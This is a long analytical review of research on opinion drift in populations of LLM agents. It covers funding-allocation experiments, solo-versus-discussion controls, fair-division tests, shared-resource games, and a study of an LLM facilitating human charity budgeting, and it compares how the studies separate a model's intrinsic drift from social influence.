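Text from other agents can influence an agent in a similar way. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), each agent's memory held meaningless labels it had recently heard from other agents. The more of its memory a label filled, the more likely the agent was to repeat it, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.93 across 18 models. To test whether funding agents are following their own record or just repeated text, a researcher could show them the same two past opinions but attribute them to somebody else. If the agents stick to those opinions just as firmly, they are following repeated text.

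In multiple choice, memory lowers the share of combinations that reach consensus on partial funding to 66.67% for Llama 3 and 73.02% for Mistral. With memory, 13 more of Llama 3's combinations fail to reach that consensus, but in eight of them fewer than 3% of agents end anywhere other than partial funding. The large change is for bombs when 16 of 18 agents start at no funding. In that case 56.1% of the group ends at no funding, while none of the 16 stay there for Thing A or housing.

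Cisneros-Velarde suggests that something like the safety bias may have returned. But from the same start, 50.3% also end at no funding when Thing A has a constructive reason in its favor, and 41.4% do when the culture appreciates Thing B. So the effect doesn't require harm, and it is hard to see why praise for Thing A would make agents less willing to fund it.

### Where the starting opinions come from

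The funding experiment gives each agent a full sentence, including a reason, and calls it the agent's current opinion. Only this sentence differs between the agents' prompts. Fadel and colleagues use personas that combine an occupation with an assigned stance. Thirteen of their 25 agents are also told that, like people, they give more weight to information that supports their beliefs. Probine and colleagues use short phrases such as "opposed" or "skeptical". In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, agents receive a passage of reasoning that the same model wrote beforehand to support the assigned position.

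Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, first ran a pilot without assigning opinions to their agents. Each agent had an age band, an occupation, a location, a news habit and a writing style, and chose its own opening opinion on a claim. All of them hedged, and the model that measured their stances scored every text at 0.00 on a scale from −1 to +1, so there was no disagreement to study.

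The researchers then assigned attitudes with phrases such as "you are sceptical of this claim" and had each agent write an opening text in its own voice. The measured stances now matched the assigned ones closely, with a correlation of 0.97 and an average error of 0.15. So the agents could express a range of views, but assigning them only a job and a home town had not produced that range.

For the eight claims in the main experiment, the researchers list default stances from −0.99 (the MMR vaccine causes autism) to +0.89 (vaccination has reduced child mortality), so the pilot doesn't show that the model is neutral on everything. How much agents hedge probably depends on the claim and on how the prompt asks about it. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), models without an assigned side likewise settled at different levels of support. When assigned a side, some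 softened, some reversed, and Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

Agents can disagree without being assigned opposing views, but the experiment has to be designed for it. In a study of political statements, El and colleagues gave agents detailed profiles based on real people, including their politics, and made them answer "agree" or "disagree". They also kept only the questions that drew the most varied answers when asked repeatedly, because discussion can't change the answer of an agent that always answers the same way.

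In most of these experiments, then, an agent's "initial opinion" is an instruction. When an agent assigned to full funding ends at 50%, the other agent's argument may have moved it, or it may have stopped playing its assigned role. Fadel and colleagues tell agents how strongly to word their assigned stance in the first round only. Among agents that read nobody else, variance fell by 45% between the first and second rounds, and hardly at all after that. Much of the original disagreement seems to have lasted only as long as the instruction. The second-round prompt also asks what the agent honestly believes, which may have contributed to the drop.

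The same caution applies to the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, in which agents stay attached to their starting opinions. That attachment represents stubbornness in people, but in a language model it may partly measure how well the agent follows its prompt.

### Reminders and instructions

Some researchers design agents to stay attached to their starting opinions. Probine and colleagues have agents consult their initial opinion before every post, so any weight a fitted formula gives to starting opinions partly reflects this design. Nasim and Fay bring back each agent's opening text in every round with a weight of 0.3. Populations that no campaign tried to influence still lost 29% to 45% of their variance, depending on the claim. This kind of reminder doesn't stop agents from converging, but there is no matching run without it to show how much it slows them down.

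The persona assigned to agents can clearly affect how varied their stances remain. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents with a "stubborn" persona kept much more varied stances than agents with a default or open-minded one. The description of the social setting also matters. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), most models kept their assigned, opposing stances over five turns when the prompt described no relationship between the agents. In other conditions, several models abandoned the assigned stance in nearly every repeat.

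General instructions to disagree have had less effect. *More Is Not More* (2026) compares three instructions in discussions among five personas on 100 questions, with the first round kept identical. Telling the personas to disagree, or to aim for wider coverage, did not make their opinions more diverse than a neutral instruction did. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, agents told to oppose the incoming message always did, but the positions in the debate rarely changed.

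The type of question can change how firmly an agent holds its answer. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert framed questions on the same topics in terms of personal values, beliefs, attitudes, opinions or intentions. When the question was about a core value, such as promoting green energy, agents that had said yes resisted peers who said no, while agents that had said no were easily won over. For attitudes, the pattern was reversed. A finding about how strongly a model resists its peers may therefore hold only for the type of question tested.

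## Do the same tendencies appear in other allocation tasks?

When Llama 3's agents start out disagreeing about Thing A, they usually end at partial funding, whichever way they answer. They may be compromising between their starting positions, which is how Cisneros-Velarde explains the equity-consensus bias. Or they may be biased toward giving competing items equal shares. Both explanations predict 50% funding for Thing A when one agent starts at full funding and the other at none.

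Other opening offers can distinguish splitting the difference from a preference for equal shares. If two agents propose shares $x$ and $y$ for Thing A, splitting the difference gives it $(x+y)/2$, while a preference for equal shares gives it 50% whatever $x$ and $y$ are.

| Opening offers for Thing A | Splitting the difference | Equal shares for two items |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 50% |
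| 100% and 60% | 80% | 50% |
| 30% and 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 100% and 100% | 100% | 50% |

Cisneros-Velarde ran the case in the last row. Llama 3's agents kept full funding when they all started there, and they stayed at no funding when they all started at that position. Both results fit a midpoint habit, but neither is decisive, because the opening sentence for full funding gives the agents no second item to share the money with, and agents may also stay at zero because of what Cisneros-Velarde calls the caution bias, a tendency to stick with zero funding or with no stated amount.

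Opening offers such as 60% and 100% would better test whether agents seek a midpoint or equal shares. The experiment has no such openings because its sentence for partial funding gives no number. The best evidence comes from later in the runs, after agents start naming percentages. One Llama 3 agent defended smaller and smaller sums for bombs as midpoints, so it was clearly not aiming for equal shares.

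### Do single models prefer equality?

Research on fair division tests this more directly, without discussion between agents. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models for the fairest way to divide a few goods among people who value them differently. They took ten problems from a 2007 study of human participants and gave each problem to each model 100 times.

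"Fairest" can mean several things. In one example, the first person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35 and 35 | Equal outcomes, with good 2 left over |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | The best result for whoever is worse off |
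| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 and 40 | The highest total |

Dividing equally here lowers the total from 120 to 70, but people often choose to do it anyway. In a problem with exactly one perfectly equal division, 32.6% of human answers proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did.

Some problems also included money, which can make up for unequal goods. In one, three people can each receive a good, worth 45, 40 and 45 to them respectively, and there are five units of money to hand out. Giving all five units to the second person leaves everyone with 45. Human respondents proposed this in 55.1% of answers, GPT-4o in 8% and Gemini in 2%. Claude and Llama 3 never proposed it.

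These failures might reflect poor calculation more than indifference to equality. The models' explanations contained logical errors and often described giving goods one at a time to whoever valued them most. Hosseini and Khanna therefore let the models choose from a menu of complete divisions of the goods. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so in over 70% of its answers overall. Llama 3 70B still chose it less than 1% of the time.

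That makes a general tendency toward equality an unlikely explanation for the funding results, because Cisneros-Velarde used the same model. However, when all the recipients valued the goods identically, every model except GPT-4o divided the money equally, even though this left some recipients better off than others. Llama 3 may therefore tend to divide money equally, as a 50% allocation to Thing A does, without tending much toward equal outcomes.

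Those four models date from 2024. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6-Terra, as recipients. Each model played one of four pirates sharing ten items and answered the same questions as 150 people. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the pirate and its own share is worth $73, more than a quarter of the total ($59). In some versions, participants judged whether the share was acceptable, and in others they could swap with another pirate.

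Between 55% and 67% of each model's answers matched those of the corresponding person. GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. The models applied stricter standards than people did. They were much more likely to approve a division in which no pirate would prefer another's share, and much less likely to approve one with weaker guarantees. But they almost never accepted a swap that made them worse off and another pirate better off, which people sometimes did.

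Han and colleagues also read the reasoning that three of the models wrote out, and found that it depended mostly on the question. When the models could see every pirate's share and had to say whether their own was acceptable, they judged it by a standard of fairness, but they considered what they would gain when deciding whether to swap.

The wording of the funding prompt could matter in the same way. Its phrase "after this interaction" may suggest that the answer should take the other agent's figure into account. Asking how to divide the budget between the two items might produce more even splits from the same model.

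Neither study tests whether a model would give up an even split to help a recipient in greater need. Han and colleagues explicitly leave need and merit out of their criteria, and Hosseini and Khanna's recipients differ only in how much they value the goods.

### When agents share a resource

In games with a shared resource, agents make agreements and then act, so researchers can compare what they say with what they take. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes one such game, GovSim, in which agents share a pool of up to 100 units, such as fish in a lake. Each round, every agent privately chooses how much to take, and what remains then doubles, up to the 100-unit limit. If the pool falls below five units, it collapses. The original game also lets agents see everyone's harvest and negotiate before the next round.

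*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) includes one of these negotiations. Four agents running on DeepSeek-V3 had each caught 10 tons of fish, while a fifth, Luke, running on GPT-4o mini, had caught 20. Another agent asked Luke why, and the group then agreed on a limit of 10 tons each. The midpoint would have been 15, so the limit looks more like a preference for equal shares than a compromise between the two amounts. But the group may also have chosen 10 tons because four of the five agents were already catching that much, or because it is the most each agent can take from a full lake sustainably.

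The limit may have come too late. If the lake started with 100 tons, the first harvest left 40, which grew back to 80. The five agents could then take only 8 tons each without shrinking the stock, and taking 10 tons each would soon empty the lake.

An agreed limit also doesn't show how much agents will take at the next harvest. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups in GovSim fail to preserve the resource, so talking is often not enough. Measuring how much talking changes the harvests requires matched runs without it. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) made that comparison over 1,000 steps of an apple-gathering game, but only with people, because groups of language models had already used up the apples in a shorter version. In all these games the agents take from a shared stock, so the results are little help in predicting what they would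 pay into a common fund.

### A charity budget decided by people

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of people dividing real money among charities. A language model facilitated some of the discussions, but only the people decided how to allocate the money. The study therefore shows how a model's text can influence people, not how a population of agents drifts.

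Each group had three members, who communicated by text. In each of three rounds, each member privately divided a budget among three charities drawn from a pool of nine, discussed it with the others for five minutes and then divided it again. The researchers paid out $7,200 in total and gave more weight to groups that agreed more closely, so participants had a reason to converge.

In the first study, with 204 people, the facilitator was Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini. It had a short prompt to help the group agree on exact percentages. The second study had 675 people and compared two versions of the Gemini facilitator with no facilitator. One version summarized what people had said and was instructed not to suggest allocations. The other intervened when it detected a problem, such as a silent member or agreement without stated reasons.

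The table shows average agreement in the second study, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Facilitator | Before discussion | After discussion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 80.7 | 28.9 |
| Summarizing | 50.4 | 82.2 | 31.8 |
| Intervening on problems | 51.1 | 77.5 | 26.4 |

The differences in gain are not statistically significant. In these averages, groups with the facilitator that intervened on problems did slightly worse than groups with no facilitator, although Parisi and colleagues describe the effects of facilitation as consistently positive. There was also little room for improvement, since at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

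Groups with a facilitator divided some of the money differently. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, the Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower when the facilitator intervened on problems and 3.8 points lower when it summarized. The analysis was exploratory, and with nine charities and two facilitators there were 18 chances to find a difference. The reported p-value, below 0.001, would survive a standard correction for that many comparisons. But members of a group influence one another, so if the test treated each person as independent, it overstated the certainty.

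Groups with the Gemini facilitator in the first study gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups without a facilitator. Every discussion in that study had a facilitator, so the groups without one presumably came from the second study, which makes this weaker evidence.

Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that repetition was part of the explanation. Facilitators often restated the splits people had proposed, which could turn an unusual suggestion into a reference point for the group. In one discussion, a participant proposed 40% for each of two animal charities and 20% for orphans' housing. Another had chosen 50%, 50% and nothing for the orphans, but added "I can definitely change". Gemini restated both splits, and the first participant offered to go up to 50% for each animal charity. Gemini then formally proposed 50/50/0 and asked each member to confirm it.

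All three accepted, and the orphans got nothing. The midpoint of the two original splits would have given them 10%. The facilitator did ask whether anyone wanted to argue for a symbolic share, and the group might have reached the same result on its own. Still, the transcript shows how a tentative suggestion can become the only option under consideration.

GPT-5 mini behaved differently in another printed discussion. It opened with three options, including an even split, and then repeatedly averaged the numbers people gave. For example, it averaged proposals of 20%, 20% and 0% for a rainforest charity to get 13%. Splitting the difference this way makes the result depend entirely on the opening offers.

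It also shows how a small mistake can change an allocation. One participant wrote "40-40-20", then clarified that the 20 was for the rainforest. GPT-5 mini counted the rainforest's number as 40, which raised the rainforest's share in its last proposal from about 14% to 21% and reduced the share for aid to Sudan. Time ran out before the group agreed.

Participants in the second study nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. In the transcripts, however, people sent slightly fewer messages with a facilitator (14 per discussion instead of 15), and the messages were no more evenly spread among the members.

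### What a real budget would add

The funding experiment leaves out much of what makes budgeting difficult. The prompt gives no total, so 50% of the funding could be any sum. It also gives no costs, so an agent can't know whether half the money would pay for half the housing or none of it. The decision has no consequences, because nobody receives the money and no agent learns how its choice turned out. No agent is accountable for its figure, and the group never has to agree on a single figure.

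Llama 3's agents often settle on partial funding, which isn't available in the participatory budget of Wrocław, Poland, described in *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025). Residents vote on projects, and the city funds them in full, in order of votes, until it has spent 4 million złoty, skipping any whose full cost no longer fits.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) similarly removes the middle option. Three people must unanimously choose one charity to receive $3, and if they can't, a random draw decides. Giving this task to language-model agents would show what they do when they can't compromise by dividing the money.

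A single model can work within a fixed budget. In one task from *EconEvals* (2025), a model has 100 attempts to buy equipment for as many workers as possible. It knows the prices and its budget, and after each affordable plan it learns how many workers the plan would support. At the hardest level, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's best plans averaged 99.6% of the highest possible score. But the model worked alone, so the task doesn't show whether discussion would move a group away from a good plan.

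A simple way to find out would be to add a total budget and a project's cost to the funding prompt. Suppose a bridge costs 60% of the budget and is useless if only half of it is built. If agents that start at 60% and 0% still settle on 30%, they are splitting the difference even though it wastes the money.

Accountability is harder to add, and none of these experiments tests it in agents. Even in the charity study, where the money was real, the participants were anonymous and knew one another only by animal names.

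## Does the drift come from the discussion or from the model?

A population's average can fall from 50% to 30% over ten rounds of discussion because of the discussion itself or because each agent has answered the same question ten times. A model can move away from its assigned opinion just because it is asked again. Researchers can't separate these two causes by observing the group, however many runs they collect.

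A solo control can. The same agents start from the same prompts and answer equally often, but they never read one another. Any change in these runs is intrinsic, meaning that the model produces it without social input. Subtracting it from the group's change leaves the social part:

$$\text{social change} = \big(\bar{x}_{\text{group}}(T)-\bar{x}_{\text{group}}(0)\big) - \big(\bar{x}_{\text{solo}}(T)-\bar{x}_{\text{solo}}(0)\big)$$

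If a group falls from 50% to 30% and the solo agents fall from 50% to 35%, the model accounts for 15 of the group's 20 points and the discussion for five. If the solo agents fall to 20%, the discussion kept the group ten points higher than the solo agents. The same subtraction works for variance or standard deviation.

The funding experiment has no control in which an agent reconsiders its opinion alone. Of the biases that Cisneros-Velarde describes, one can guess that the caution and safety biases could still appear in such a control. The equity-consensus bias could not, because it requires two figures to compromise between. When Llama 3's agents all start at full funding for bombs, each one at first reads only its own opinion repeated by another agent, yet nearly all of them abandon it. This suggests that the change is intrinsic to the model but doesn't prove it, because the first agent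 to object can influence the others. Runs without an outside campaign, which Nasim and Fay use as a baseline, don't settle the question either, because their agents still read one another.

### Electric cars, with and without a debate

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) makes this comparison using government subsidies for electric vehicles as the topic. Ten agents, all copies of one model, each get a one-sentence persona, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical. In each of 20 rounds, every agent reads the statements from the previous round, writes its own, and then fills in a questionnaire.

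The questionnaire has six statements, which agents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three favor subsidies and three oppose them, for example by saying that the market should decide how quickly electric cars replace petrol cars. If all six count equally, an agent's opinion is

$$x = \frac{\text{average rating of the three "for" items} - \text{average rating of the three "against" items}}{6}$$

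which runs from −1 to +1. An agent that rates the first three at 6 and the others at 2 scores 0.67. One that rates everything at 6 scores zero, so a habit of agreeing can't pass for support.

The control keeps the personas, the questionnaire and each agent's record of its own recent opinions, but removes the statements. The standard deviation of opinions was 0.47 at the start, and the table shows it after 20 rounds. The paper gives the solo figures for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 5, and the other four are calculated from the differences it reports.

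| Model | With discussion | Without discussion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | +0.09 |

Opus 5 agents end discussions far closer together than GPT-4.1 agents, but they converge just as far in the control, where agents don't read each other's views. GPT-4.1 agents drift apart in the control, and discussion limits that drift. GPT-4.1 therefore seems easier to persuade than Opus 5, although the discussions alone suggest the opposite. Sonnet 5 groups end discussions less divided than they began, but more divided than the same agents would have been alone.

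With only three to five runs per condition, the difference of 0.02 for Opus 5 may well be noise. These figures also measure only the spread, so the table would look the same if Opus 5 agents settled on one position when working alone and a different one in a group.

The researchers then used more committed personas, five strongly for subsidies and five strongly against. One is a climate scientist who considers rapid subsidies a moral necessity, and another is the head of a taxpayers' union who opposes large public spending on principle. Without peers, every agent in all five models tested stayed on its own side for 20 rounds, but many agents left their side when they had peers.

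| Model | Spread, with discussion | Spread, without | Average move, with discussion | Average move, without | Kept their side in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 60% |

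During discussion, only 60% of Opus 5 agents stayed on their side of the midpoint. Another 20% crossed it, so the remaining 20% presumably stopped exactly on it. Other agents clearly do influence Opus 5, even though discussion barely changed its spread in the first table. Its agents had probably already converged on their own with the milder personas, leaving little spread for discussion to reduce, though the study doesn't test this. Subtraction assumes that the intrinsic and social parts add up, and it can miss a social effect when the solo agents already nearly agree.

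The opposite mistake is possible with GPT-4.1, whose agents don't need allies to become more extreme. In discussion, its pro-subsidy agents moved from +0.67 to +0.91 on average, which could look like the effect of allies encouraging one another. But the population ended even more widely spread without any peers (0.85 instead of 0.75).

When the researchers changed the topic to a four-day working week, the models ranked in much the same order by their final spread in discussion (rank correlation 0.83). This suggests that the differences come from the models and not just from the topic. However, both topics are economic policies, and the paper gives solo results only for electric vehicles.

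Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also point out a limit of their control, since agents in the solo runs neither read nor write statements. Writing an argument every round could soften or harden an agent's opinion even if nobody read it.

### Agents that write but have no readers

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested the effect of writing separately from the effect of conversation. Eight agents divided a budget among five categories. The budget was either $10 million for community grants or $5 million to help a workplace adapt to new technology. Half the agents received a private brief stressing one set of priorities, and half received a brief stressing another. For 30 rounds, agents talked in pairs with others that had the same brief. In the solo control, agents got the same briefs but wrote three private passages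 per round instead of talking. A third set got the briefs but neither wrote nor talked.

Every agent answers a ten-item personality questionnaire covering five traits before and after the 30 rounds. The main measure, which doesn't involve budgets, is the total amount an agent's scores moved across the five traits, counting movement in either direction.

| Condition | Community grants | Workplace budget |
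|---|---|---|
| Brief only | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Brief and solo writing | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Brief and discussion | 1.680 | 1.625 |

In the community-grant task, the change is 0.92 larger with discussion than with the brief alone, and 0.69 larger with solo writing. In the other task, the figures are 0.91 and 0.71. Writing without a partner therefore reproduces about three quarters of the effect. The remaining difference (0.23 and 0.20) is not statistically significant, but with only five solo runs per task, the study could easily miss a real social effect of that size. The paper's title credits social interaction, which is fair if that means talking, writing and remembering together, but the data don't support so strong a claim about agents influencing one another.

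Nobody has checked whether writing changes opinions on subsidies as much as it changes answers to personality questions. If it does, writing statements may have caused part of the drift among the committed Opus 5 agents.

One effect in Zheng and colleagues' runs does seem to come from the discussion. Agents that talked to one another increasingly described the budget in the same words, and they shared more of these words with agents in their own half than with agents in the other half. Solo agents with the same briefs showed no such trend.

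The budgets moved too, but the control for them is weaker. One agent split its budget 25/30/15/10/20 before the discussions and 30/25/20/10/15 after them. Its twin, which had the same brief but no interaction, gave the first split both times. The researchers collected these answers at temperature zero, and the twin presumably received the same prompt twice, so its answer had no chance to change and can't show how much an agent's budget would change without discussion.

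### Softer alone, one-sided together

In the solo control used by Fadel and colleagues, each agent reads its own previous text and writes a new one for ten rounds, so it still writes and can still change its mind. The first-round texts are identical in the solo and group runs, so any difference between the runs must arise after the first round.

The average variance started at 0.573. By round ten it had fallen to 0.113 in groups and to 0.324 among solo agents, which did not read other agents' responses. The variance therefore fell by 0.460 in groups and by 0.249 among solo agents, so 54% of the groups' fall also occurred without discussion. Averaged over the individual runs, solo agents lost 44% of their variance.

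Groups still lost more variance than solo runs, ending with a lower variance than the matching solo run in 98 of 108 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because each of the 36 solo runs is the control for three group runs. The average extra loss was 0.212, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.166 to 0.260 that accounts for this sharing. The count was also 98 of 108 when the researchers used the positions that agents declared for themselves, so the separate scoring model is unlikely to have created the result.

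Agents also tended to become more moderate alone and more extreme in groups. Fadel and colleagues measured how far opinions were from neutral, regardless of side. That distance started at 0.70, then fell to 0.60 among solo agents and rose to 0.78 in groups. It increased in only three of 36 solo runs but in 69 of 108 group runs. In 53 groups, every agent that still held a position was on the same side.

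So reading other agents' text affects the drift here, but the design doesn't show why. The researchers did not check whether solo agents drift toward the model's own default position. The amount of text may also contribute, since an agent in a fully connected group reads 24 extra passages, which makes the persona a smaller part of its prompt. This is only a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by giving solo agents 24 rewordings of their own previous text.

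*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) uses an even simpler solo control. It measures single exchanges in eight small open models. The prompt makes it look as though the model has already stated its confidence in a claim, such as that goldfish remember things for only three seconds. The model then reads either another participant's estimate or, in the control, the message "Please reconsider your estimate."

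After Llama 3.1 8B read a peer's opinion, 41.4% of its new estimates were outside the range between its earlier estimate and the peer's, which averaging the two could not produce. The share fell to 3.7% after correcting for how the model's estimates shift when it is only asked to reconsider. In the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, the same correction lowered the share from 68.3% to 38.0%. Much of the apparent overreaction to another agent, though not all of it, would therefore have happened without the peer's opinion.

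Another way to separate the two sources is to check when a change first appears, which needs no extra runs. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, added behavioral rules to agents' prompts in a game where cooperation can spread from partner to partner. Some effects on contributions appeared in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so contagion can't explain them, even if the final totals look exactly like contagion. A change that appears later may still be intrinsic, though.

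### Splitting one movement into several pulls

*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, by Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, separates the causes statistically instead of running agents alone. Two agents discuss a statement for five rounds, and their agreement with it runs from −2 to +2. The researchers describe each change in agent $i$'s opinion as a sum of four pulls:

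$$\Delta x_i = \alpha\,(x_j - x_i) + \beta_{\text{topic}}\,(b - x_i) + \beta_{\text{agree}}\,(2 - x_i) + \beta_{\text{anchor}}\,(x_1(0) - x_i)$$

The first term pulls the agent toward its partner's current opinion $x_j$. The second, the topic bias, pulls it toward the model's default position $b$. The agreement bias pulls it toward "strongly agree" regardless of the statement. The anchoring bias applies only to the agent that speaks second and pulls it toward the other agent's starting opinion. The full version also adds random noise and makes each pull fade over the rounds at its own rate.

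An experiment can separate these pulls by varying the partner's position and the wording of the statement. If an agent at +1 moves the same way whether its partner is at −2 or +2, the partner has no influence. Negating the statement separates the topic bias from the agreement bias because it flips the sign of the default position but doesn't change the pull toward "agree".

Suppose an agent ends at +1.5 on "artificial intelligence is dangerous" and at +0.5 on "artificial intelligence is not dangerous". If its view were consistent, the two scores would be opposites, such as +1 and −1. In a simplified calculation, half the difference between the agent's scores, 0.5, reflects its view about artificial intelligence, and half their sum, 1, reflects its readiness to agree with any statement.

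A Bayesian method estimates the strength of each pull. It starts with a wide range of plausible values and narrows it to those that fit the observed changes, so each estimate is a range. The data cover six models and twelve topics, with 25 discussions for each combination of starting opinions.

On its own, the topic bias explained more of the movement than any other pull in all six models, and the partner's opinion usually came second. In GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the partner's estimated effect tended to be larger than that of the topic bias, so discussion had a larger share in the movement, but these two models also changed their opinions least. The agreement bias was strong in Llama, slightly reversed in Qwen and close to zero in GPT-4o mini and Grok. Anchoring predicted very little.

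The default positions were close to the scientific consensus on topics such as vaccination and closer to neutral on matters of taste, such as whether Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky. They roughly matched the answers the models gave when they had no assigned opinion.

Without solo runs, though, "topic bias" covers any steady pull that doesn't depend on the partner's position. If discussing a subject made agents more moderate whatever their partner thought, the formula would probably count that as topic bias. Having an agent discuss the subject only with itself would show whether this happens.

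Brockers and colleagues made one direct test of where the pull comes from. They fine-tuned the model Mixtral, that is, trained it further on a small, selected set of Telegram messages about climate change. Another model had sorted the messages into five levels of agreement that the issue is important. With 725 messages per level, they produced five versions of Mixtral.

The default position rose steadily with the opinion in the training messages. In the version trained on strong disagreement, the default was on the negative side of the scale, unlike in any other model in this comparison. Changing a model's weights therefore changed where its agents settled. This is stronger evidence that the drift comes from the model than a good statistical fit would be, though the test covers only one model and one topic.

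The prompt also contributed to the drift. Each fine-tuned version started its discussions with the opinion that matched its training, and ordinary Mixtral shows a weaker form of the same pattern from its starting prompts alone. Prompting the version trained on strong disagreement to agree would show whether the training or the prompt has the stronger effect.

### Arguments that work in one direction

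The direction of drift can also depend on which arguments agents accept. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues had 140 agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. The opening statement said in some runs that it was the same ship, and in others that it was completely different. Each agent's opinion was its level of agreement with that statement, from 0 to 6.

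Mistral's populations came to agree with the statement they were given, both when it said the ship was the same and when it said the ship was different. Llama 3's populations came to agree that the ship was the same, but ended up mildly disagreeing that it was different. So in three of the four cases, agents moved toward agreeing with the statement.

The published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), reports that agents accepted arguments more often from partners that agreed with the statement more than they did. Mistral's agents accepted more than 60% of arguments from these partners, but as few as 20% from partners that agreed less. Llama's agents showed a milder tilt in the same direction. The researchers therefore reject sycophancy as the explanation, since it would mean that agents adopt whatever their partner thinks.

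A small calculation shows how this moves a group. Suppose that two Mistral agents at 2 and 4 each hear the other's argument. The lower one moves up a step with a probability of 0.6 and the upper one moves down a step with a probability of 0.2, so their average rises by

$$\frac{0.6-0.2}{2} = 0.2 \text{ steps}$$

An agent that rejects an argument moves a step away from its partner. Agents more often reject arguments that express less agreement, so rejections should add to the rise.

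The researchers compared their populations with two artificial ones. When agents moved at random, opinions stayed evenly spread. When agents always accepted the other's argument, most ended at "strongly disagree", which the researchers count as further evidence against sycophancy. But agents that always take a step toward a random partner should gather near the middle of the scale. The comparison can't support any conclusion until this result is explained, so the acceptance rates are better evidence.

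In this experiment, an agent can change its opinion only after hearing an argument. A solo control would therefore show no drift, and subtracting it from the group's drift would attribute the whole change to discussion. But the arguments succeed more often in one direction because of how the model responds to them. A solo control can show whether agents need one another to change their opinions, but the model may still determine the direction of the change.

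### Why does funding end in the middle and immigration at one end?

Llama 3 agents usually settle on partial funding for Thing A when they start evenly split. By contrast, one side of a contested question disappears in about half of Fadel and colleagues' groups. No study has put both kinds of question to the same agents under the same rules, so any explanation of the difference is a conjecture.

The two outcomes may come from the same habit. Suppose that agents always meet halfway, but each meeting also pushes both of them a little in one direction. With no push, agents at 0% and 100% agree on 50% and stay there. With a push of five points per meeting, they reach 100% after ten meetings. Compromise removes the disagreement, and the push decides where the agreement ends up. Dhayalkar makes the same point in general form. If each step shifts the average by $b$ and $b$ is positive, then after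 $T$ steps it is

$$m(T) = \min\{1,\; m(0) + Tb\}$$

on a scale from 0 to 1, so with enough steps it reaches the end of the scale wherever it started.

On this view, discussions of Thing A end in the middle because the model has no leaning on a placeholder, whereas it does have one on immigration or abortion. The runs on bombs fit this quite well, because the model does react to bombs and one-sided endings occur there too, even though the topic is still funding.

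Fadel and colleagues' solo agents also leaned to one side. The agents' assigned positions averaged zero, but by round ten the average opinion of the solo agents was typically 0.29 from neutral, on one side or the other. In the groups that ended on one side without complete agreement, it was typically 0.95 from neutral. So agents lean even without discussion, but they lean much further when they read one another. A fixed push can't explain this difference by itself, since it would affect the solo agents too. Selective acceptance could explain the rest, because it works only when there are arguments to accept.

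What agents can see may also matter. In the funding experiment, an agent reads one other opinion at a time and never learns which side is ahead. Fadel and colleagues' agents read at least three others and often all 24, so they can see even a majority that arose by chance, and may follow it.

The funding and immigration questions also differ in what their middle answers mean. Money is easy to divide, and a group that drifted down to 10% would still count as having compromised on partial funding. On immigration, the middle of the scale means having no view, and being prompted for an honest belief may discourage that answer.

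An experiment could separate these explanations because they predict different results. The same agents could discuss both whether immigration should rise and what share of a budget should go to settling immigrants. For each question, they would read messages from either one other agent at a time or all of them, with a solo control for each version. If agents who read one partner at a time still end up on one side of the first question, a visible majority is not the cause. If they also end up on one side of the budget question, the lack of something to divide is not the cause either.

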